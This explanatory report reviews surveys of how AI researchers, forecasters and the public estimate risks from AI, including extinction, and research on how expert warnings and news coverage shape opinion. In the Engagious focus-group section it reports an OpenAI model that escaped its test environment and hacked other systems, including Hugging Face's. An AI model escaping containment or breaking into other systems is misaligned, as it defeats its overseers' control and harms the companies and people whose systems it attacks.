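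No newer survey has replaced the one from 2023, although AI has changed enormously since. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put the same question to 241 AI models and still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. The models learned from human writing, so their 10% estimate is hardly independent evidence.

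In an earlier study, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts saw about a one in three chance that machines as capable as people would turn out badly for humanity. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Oddly, it was still 5% seven years later, despite rapid progress in AI. Researchers may have been giving a general impression of "unlikely but possible" rather than an estimate they update as AI improves.

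Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and wanted funding for research on each risk instead. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat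 to humanity.

AI Impacts mainly responds to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or very little thought gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

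This convincingly answers the charge that activists produced the result, but it strengthens Dietterich's complaint. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same number as everyone else, the number probably doesn't come from careful analysis.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, which is inconsistent with the general figure of 5%, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Members of the public made the same mistake when YouGov named nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction. AI Impacts concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent, and that it isn't clear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. It is less concerned about the experiment in which "1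 in X" answers were vastly lower than percentages, because it argues that someone who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

AI Impacts sent its survey to about 20,000 researchers, 15% responded, and half of those put the risk at 5% or more. Even if everyone who didn't respond thought the risk was zero, about 7% of the researchers contacted would still put it at 5% or more. This refutes the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously, and Grace gives refuting that claim as one reason for doing the survey. It doesn't show that 5% is the typical view in the field, let alone the real risk.

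### What researchers worry about most

AI researchers rarely mention extinction when they can answer in their own words. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers around the world what one thing worried them most about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 answers into topics in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%, less than hype about AI (5.1%).

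The 3.4% is slightly too low as a measure of how many worry about losing control of AI, because the team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Since one answer could fall under several topics, the three together account for at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority.

O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. They also criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as able to predict the future, and argue that a single probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. The criticism is reasonable, but the two results are compatible. Researchers, like voters, can believe in a danger without ranking it first. A researcher who sees a 5% chance that AI will end or permanently disempower humanity may still worry most about fraud, which is happening already.

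The researchers' worries also depend on what they think AI will become. In 2024, 51% of them thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at most mental work, was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. By the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This somewhat weakens Dietterich's objection to assuming very capable machines, but not his objection to guesswork.

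### Who counts as an expert?

People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe give much higher estimates than other researchers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a small summit. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI. Some respondents distinguished sharply between the two outcomes. One put extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

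People go into AI safety because they think the danger is serious, so a low estimate from this group would have been surprising. Self-selection can also raise estimates among non-specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a version of the 2023 question before the event began, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%.

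The specialists chose their work because they think it matters, but that isn't by itself a reason to ignore them. Astronomers who search for dangerous asteroids did the same, and people don't hold it against them. However, other astronomers can check an asteroid's orbit, and there is no comparable way to check an estimated 25% chance of disaster.

Superforecasters are an obvious alternative to AI experts, because they have forecast other questions accurately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. Their record on AI is less impressive, however. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups had given less than a 10% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters had given the lower chance.

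The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger, hoping that discussion would bring them closer. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts on relevant subjects, predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, predicted 0.12%. Debate had hardly changed either group's views. Their estimates were much closer, at about 40% and 30%, for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. The groups apparently disagreed more about how soon AI could do enormous harm than about whether it could.

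These are the medians side by side:

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the debate | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| Concerned experts in the debate | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
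| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

Estimates seem to depend more on who is asked than on which outcome they are asked about. The sceptics and the concerned experts answered the same question after the same discussions, and their medians differ by a factor of more than 160.

An expert's profession may matter less than these figures suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy, but those forecasts were mostly about AI's progress and use, not disasters. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Including them might have lowered the figure for extinction and drawn more attention to discrimination,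 but no one has tested this.

Response rates don't show which survey to believe. AI Impacts gives 15% for its own survey and 4% for UCL's, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey. Of the 99,516 people UCL invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, but only 4,260 (about 4%) gave answers that the team analysed. Unlike UCL, AI Impacts paid its respondents, which probably helped it reach people with no strong views.

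Response rates are no better in surveys of the public. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) gives a cumulative response rate of 3% for a 2024 survey of American adults, counting everyone who declined to join its panel or later dropped out as a nonrespondent. Pew can partly correct for this because the census shows how many Americans are young, female or college-educated, but nobody knows how to correct a sample of AI experts because no census of them exists.

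### Why the public is gloomier but expects fewer accidents

That 2024 survey was half of the most detailed comparison between experts and the public. Pew also questioned 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how far apart the two groups were:

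| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |

The ratio of men to women among the experts affects these results, but not enough to close the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would be about 50%, still almost three times the public's.

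The public is much more pessimistic than experts about AI's overall effect, yet in LEAP it gave much lower odds of a major accident. Both results appeared in the same LEAP panel, so differences between the two surveys can't explain the contrast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the eighth wave, a few weeks before the accident question, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

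The two views are compatible, because a technology can do a great deal of good and still cause terrible accidents. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but most people would say motor vehicles have done more good than harm. Someone who expects AI to run hospitals, power grids and aircraft by 2050 has reason to expect both large benefits and, eventually, an accident that kills 50 people.

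Experts expect AI to become far more important than the public does. On a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8, LEAP's expert panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 at 8.06 on average, and the public rated it at 7.25. Experts also thought that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the public's median was 2037. People who expect AI to be a little more important than credit cards can easily believe it will make life worse without believing it will kill anyone.

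The public's pessimism is mostly about other things. In Pew's surveys, 56% of the public and 25% of experts were very or extremely concerned about job losses. For people losing touch with one another, the figures were 57% and 37%. The two groups hardly differed on several other harms. About two-thirds of each were highly concerned about inaccurate information, and 55% of each about biased decisions.

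UCL's results are similar, though they compare researchers worldwide with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the main harms. But 36% of the public thought AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists and 21% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits.

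One of Pew's findings seems to conflict with LEAP's. Pew found that 35% of the public but only 20% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans over the next 20 years. LEAP's figure for the public is also 35%, but it is a median probability rather than a share of people. Pew also left "major harm" undefined, so respondents could count mass unemployment or loneliness, which worry the public more than experts. An expert who sees a 62% chance of an accident that kills 50 people might well call major harm to humans only "somewhat likely". Experts may also have become more worried between Pew's survey in 2024 and LEAP's in 2026, as AI became more capable.

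The LEAP result still needs some caution because its public group was far more optimistic than Pew's (42% positive compared with 17%), while the experts in the two surveys were almost equally optimistic. LEAP's public group may be unusually interested in technology, or they may have reacted differently to the answer options. Asking an ordinary national sample LEAP's accident question would show whether the 27-point gap with experts is real.

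The gap over extinction is smaller and less consistent. In 2022, college graduates answering in percentages gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. In Rethink Priorities' survey of Americans, the median was about 15%, well above what most AI researchers say. So the public appears to underestimate ordinary AI disasters by the experts' standard, but there is no good evidence that it underestimates the risk of extinction.

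Experts and the public agree most about regulation. In Pew's surveys, about six in ten adults and 56% of experts were more concerned that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those in private business.

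## Do warnings from experts change public opinion?

Expert warnings make people slightly more likely to believe in a danger, especially people who have heard little about it. There is much less evidence that the change lasts or makes people want more action. Most of the research is about climate change, on which scientists agree, but AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI also come from people who sell it.

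### The gateway belief model

Many people underestimate how many scientists think humans are warming the planet. According to the gateway belief model, this estimate is a "gateway" to their other views on climate change. Under the model, telling them the true figure, about 97%, raises their estimate, which makes them more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that people cause it, and more worried about it. These changes in turn increase their support for action.

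Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans, most of whom saw some version of the 97% message. It raised their estimates of scientific agreement by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Participants also rated their beliefs, worry and support for action from 0 to 100. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points more worry. The two beliefs also increased worry, by 0.07 and 0.13 points for each point of belief. The total change in worry for each point of perceived agreement was therefore

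0.07 + (0.12 × 0.07) + (0.15 × 0.13) ≈ 0.098

Support for action rose by 0.08 for each point of either belief and by 0.19 for each point of worry:

(0.12 × 0.08) + (0.15 × 0.08) + (0.098 × 0.19) ≈ 0.040

Multiplying this by 12.8 gives about 0.5, so even if every step of the model is right, the message raised support for action by only about half a point out of 100.

Dan Kahan's *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017) disputed the later steps. About 100 of the participants were in a control group that read unrelated news, and their belief in climate change rose as much as that of the people who saw the message. The two groups' final support for action differed by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. Kahan argued that perceived agreement was only correlated with the later steps. Van der Linden's team replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message did affect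 key beliefs, and supported this with a large replication.

Kahan seems right that the 2015 experiment did not demonstrate the later steps, but it didn't refute them either. The margin of error on the difference in support was about 4.5 points, nine times the effect the model implies.

Larger studies have since found small effects on belief. Rode et al. (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found that messages about scientific agreement shifted attitudes to climate change by 0.09 standard deviations. Conservatives did not respond significantly differently from liberals, and the messages showed little sign of backfiring.

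Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested the consensus message on 10,527 people. It raised perceived scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, belief in climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, and worry by 0.05, but had no direct effect on support for public action. If we picked one person who saw the message and one who didn't, the person who saw it would give the higher estimate of scientific agreement about 63% of the time, but would have the stronger belief in climate change only 52% or 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Adding that 88% of climate experts call the situation a crisis made no further difference.

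The effects may also fade. Kahan cites an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which the message made Americans think it more likely that humans were causing climate change. Six months later, their estimates no longer differed significantly from their initial ones. But a single message is a weak test of a long campaign, and van der Linden and colleagues argue that people would need to hear it many times from sources they trust.

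### What happens when experts disagree

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half of the researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. AI has no equivalent of the 97% figure for climate change. Under the gateway model, publicising the survey result accurately could reassure as many people as it alarmed, because the effect depends on what they had assumed. Someone who thought only 20% of researchers were that worried would revise the estimate up by 30 points, and someone who thought 80% were would revise it down by 30. If the 0.12 from the climate experiment applied to AI, the first person's own belief in the danger would rise by 3.6 points out of 100, and the second person's would fall by the same amount.

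Hearing about disagreement can weaken belief in a risk. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes research in which people perceived less scientific agreement after reading news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space. According to PsyPost's *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, even brief exposure to climate misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, which tended to reduce their worry and support for action.

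It also matters who disagrees. In three small experiments, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, had people read short news articles about a scientist's claim, such as that moonlit nights lure a species of swift above 4,000 metres. Each article also quoted someone who called the finding debatable. People trusted the scientist less, and believed the claim less, when the critic was an expert in the same field. Every article included a critic, so the experiments can't show how much disagreement itself reduces trust or belief. But they suggest that warnings about AI face an unusually difficult kind of opposition. Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the fear of extinction, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent people who warn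 about it. The debate is also bad-tempered, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that it has begun to turn tribal online.

The gateway model omits the possibility that disagreement among experts could itself be alarming. If half the engineers who inspected a bridge thought it had a 5% chance of collapsing, most drivers would take another route without waiting for the other half to agree. People may not think about AI this way, but a message could encourage them to. An experiment could easily test whether "experts disagree about whether this is safe" has the same effect as "experts disagree about whether this is dangerous", which describes the same situation.

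### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so people who thought the risk was 1% could sign it alongside people who thought it was 50%.

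In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement that went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did people as different as Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The heads of the three companies did not sign. Under this proposal, scientific disagreement would be a reason to wait.

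Most Americans agree with the 2023 CAIS statement on AI when pollsters show it to them. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed in the organization's earlier survey. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of American voters, 70% agreed, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. These polls don't show that the statement persuaded anyone, since people who agreed with it may already have held that view.

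Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% disagreed with the statement. Of those, 36% said other problems mattered more, often citing climate change, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Younger dissenters were more likely than older ones to give this reason (43% compared with 28%). Another 23% of dissenters rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet.

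Fewer people gave reasons to think AI could never be dangerous. About 9% of dissenters said humans would stay in control, and one didn't understand why people wouldn't just shut the computer off. About 9% mentioned AI's benefits, 5% said AI wasn't capable of causing harm, often because it has no feelings, and 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Only about 7% of the whole sample both opposed the statement and wrote that AI would not cause extinction (23% of 31%). More opponents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, which apparently led people to rank the three risks. Some of them may still want government to act on AI. Rethink Priorities also noticed that many opponents argued only that AI is not dangerous yet, without saying why there would be time to act later.

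### Experiments with warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on warnings about AI, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three studies in 2024, they recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

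The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another, roughly the effect of one reader in four moving up one point. This doesn't necessarily mean people became more worried, because they were asked how capable AI was of causing the harm or how likely it was to do so. People in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

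Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the present harms of AI. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted for the three or four positive results that so many tests would normally produce by chance. In the second study, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third study found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, well within chance. Talk of extinction therefore seems unlikely to distract people much or reliably, though there is a hint of distraction in the second study. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present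 ones.

Much longer exposure to the argument might be expected to do more than five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with a moderator for 35 more, and then took questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who already knew the arguments well moved least:

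| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from just two people. The broader pattern resembles the result of the 27-country climate experiment, in which the message also worked better on people less familiar with it.

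The Harvard result is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of those surveyed already agreed with the 2023 statement. Although the survey was anonymous, they may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, ran the survey themselves and had no control group. In the climate experiment, people who had only read unrelated news also gave higher answers the second time, so some of the six-point increase at Harvard might have occurred without the talk. The Harvard participants also chose from seven ranges, some 20 points wide. They described their earlier familiarity only at the end, when people who had changed their minds may have felt that they had known little before.

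None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether the effect lasts. YouGov's polls offer a rough check. The share of Americans concerned that AI would end humanity was ten points lower in late 2024 than in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement. Other events could have hidden a lasting effect, but concern did not rise steadily after the statement.

Warnings may also need to include a solution. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports on a master's project at Oxford that tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message mattered most for making people see AI as risky. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important than frightening them for gaining their support for it. This fits psychologists' idea that people avoid a subject when they feel threatened but see no effective response.

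Simply citing expert agreement may be one of the weaker ways to change public opinion about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI and found that tangible consequences for jobs and children were more compelling than appeals to consensus. In YouGov's 2023 experiment on a six-month pause in AI development, mentioning the technology leaders who had called for one raised support by only a few points. Support was 60% in the YouGov version that mentioned leaders on both sides. A separate Rethink Priorities poll that also mentioned both sides found 51% support and 25% opposition. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" leaders wanted a pause, which may explain part of the difference, but the samples also differed.

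### Do people trust those who warn them?

Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the people who run AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four Americans said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

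Among young adults, leaders who have issued warnings are no more trusted than those who haven't. TechSpot describes a CNBC poll that asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. In the poll, 31% trusted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who signed the 2023 statement, and 30% trusted Elon Musk, who had called for a pause. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who did neither, were trusted by 35% and 29%. Common Dreams (2026) reports that more than two-thirds distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also signed the statement.

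The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes a national survey in which Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because of doubts about their prudence. This distrust need not weaken a warning, because someone who thinks AI researchers are reckless already has a reason to believe that what they are building is dangerous.

People interpret warnings from company leaders in opposite ways. Some find them especially credible because a business has no obvious reason to call its own product a threat to humanity. Research on persuasion supports this reaction. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than for weaker ones.

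Others see the warnings as marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and that appeals to investors. An essay in Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that it costs companies far less to draw attention to a hypothetical danger than to deal with the harm they are already causing. If companies do hope to distract people this way, Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that it doesn't work very well.

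The disagreement is about how often executives would issue such warnings if there were no danger. Suppose someone begins with a 10% belief that AI is a serious threat, and thinks 60% of executives would warn of it if it were. If a false alarm would damage the business, perhaps only 10% would raise one. The warning is then six times as likely if the threat is real, and by Bayes' rule the person's belief should rise to 40%. If warnings are good publicity and 40% would issue one even without a threat, the belief should rise only to about 14%.

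A warning is therefore more convincing when the speaker gives something up to make it. An executive gives up very little by signing a one-sentence statement. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and it is hard to see a commercial motive for his warnings. Company decisions are harder to interpret. TechSpot notes that OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's "critical" cyber capabilities. A delay costs money, but by announcing the reason, OpenAI also told customers how capable the model was.

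A proper test of the two readings would give people the same warning and vary only what the speaker stood to gain or lose. Some existing studies come close. In van Antwerpen and colleagues' experiments, students took some account of a critic's vested interests, but the other two groups largely ignored them. If people react to AI executives in the same way, many will not consider the motive. However, the articles in those experiments were about uncontroversial science and mentioned the interest only in passing. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) covers an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The data could show which source people find most credible, but not whether a company gains credibility by speaking against its own interest.

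*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes how focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women reacted to a script about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Yet Republicans have become more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies, according to Axios (2026), which reports that OpenAI's reputation score is now 12 points higher among Republicans. Trusting a company apparently does not mean believing its chief executive's warnings. Trust may even make the warnings less convincing, since someone who thinks a company is competent has less reason to expect a disaster.

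In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect and that catastrophe no longer seemed an implausible scare story. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were few groups, the participants were different, and other parts of the script had also changed. But the result fits the evidence that people judge risks by the examples they can recall.

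The groups in July supported all six safety policies in the script, including government testing of AI systems and a way to switch the systems off in a crisis. The conservatives wanted these safeguards even though the executives' warnings had not convinced them that AI could be catastrophic.

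## How has news coverage shaped concern about AI?

Most people who hear experts' warnings about AI hear them through the news. Coverage of AI risk has grown enormously since 2022, but far more of it is about jobs, misuse and bias than about machines escaping human control, and the public's worries are much the same. It is harder to show that the coverage caused those worries, since answers to at least one repeated poll question hardly changed when news about AI agents turned alarming in autumn 2026.

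### Signals and ripples

The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 probably killed nobody, but it devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes these effects and tries to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have such large consequences.

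Their answer borrows from communications theory. An accident or a worrying report sends out signals through "stations" such as scientists, government agencies, news media, campaign groups and friends. Each station drops some signals, strengthens others and adds its own interpretation. People then respond, for example by protesting or avoiding a product, and the effects of their responses spread like ripples. For example, when Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of a contaminated soft cheese, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese then fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who had made it.

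Kasperson and colleagues expected a risk to seem larger when there is a lot of information about it, experts dispute it, the reports are dramatic, and it calls up powerful images. They also stressed what an event seems to reveal about the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small accident at a reactor or genetics laboratory can cause a great deal because it suggests that nobody is in control.

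Stations can also make a risk seem smaller. The paper's examples include radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt. The filtering may start before journalists hear of a risk. In 1984, when the public was very anxious about food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two in its assessment of a pesticide called EDB. It knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical. The public therefore heard about EDB in food and water from the start, but not in the air.

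Amplification does not require a journalist either. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew as they retold it.

Critics object that the word "amplification" assumes a correct level of risk from which the public departs. Kasperson and colleagues deny this, writing that risk does not divide into "true" and "distorted" kinds. They add that technical estimates leave out real harms, such as lost trust, so a strong public reaction may partly correct those estimates. But the puzzle they began with was still about risks that experts call minor, and *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) starts from the same puzzle. The critics seem right, because calling a signal amplified requires knowing its original strength.

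Judged against the experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the public underestimates the chance of a large AI accident (35% against the experts' 62%), but it overestimates job losses when judged against Pew's experts. News coverage could be playing down accidents and exaggerating job losses. Expert estimates of the risk of extinction vary too widely to tell whether the news exaggerates it. Researchers can still study which harms get the most coverage and whether concern changes when coverage does.

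### What the coverage is about

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for a term for AI and a term for risk, such as "danger", "fear" or "crisis". The share of articles containing both rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022.

The 7.70% is too high as a measure of articles about AI risk, because the two terms can refer to unrelated things. Shen used a computer model to sort the articles into 18 topics and read the 20 most typical articles in each. In one topic, none of the 20 discussed a harm from AI. But false matches could explain a 25-fold increase only if they had become far more common.

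*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list the negative effects of AI in each article and sort them into seven types of risk. The model found at least one negative effect in 12,385 articles, or 40%. The researchers could not collect articles behind paywalls, so some leading newspapers may be under-represented.

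The American articles differed by the political leaning of the outlet. These are the shares of articles with a negative effect that mentioned each type of risk, and one article can count under several:

| Type of risk | All US outlets | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
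| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets often raised different concerns under the same type of risk. On malicious use, right-leaning outlets wrote about governments making AI "woke", while left-leaning ones wrote about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. The safety and failures of AI systems, another type of risk, appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. Left-leaning outlets covering it tended to describe chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones extinction or the loss of human control. Conservative readers were evidently hearing about extinction too, which is consistent with the small gap between the parties in polls about it.

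Extinction is a minor theme in news coverage overall. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied a similar method to English-language news from 27 countries over the same period. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental risk. Societal risks ranked first, followed by legal and rights-related risks.

The public's worries follow a similar pattern, since Americans are much more likely to be very concerned about deepfakes or job losses than about extinction. That doesn't prove that people get their priorities from the news, because deepfakes and layoffs are already happening, and both journalists and the public have reason to pay attention to them.

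### Is the news unusually gloomy about AI?

North American news is more negative about AI than news elsewhere, but it is more negative about other subjects too. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 about other subjects, all dating from January 2022 to September 2024, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two AI models judged each article's tone and stated its moral, such as a lesson about caution or progress.

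An estimated 33% of North American newspaper articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were negative, so these newspapers' coverage of AI was, if anything, less negative than their other coverage.

North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points after the researchers adjusted for tone, so they conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence, because adjusting for tone may go too far. An article about a chatbot that harmed a child is negative because of what the chatbot did, so removing the effect of tone also removes some of the concern about AI that the study set out to measure.

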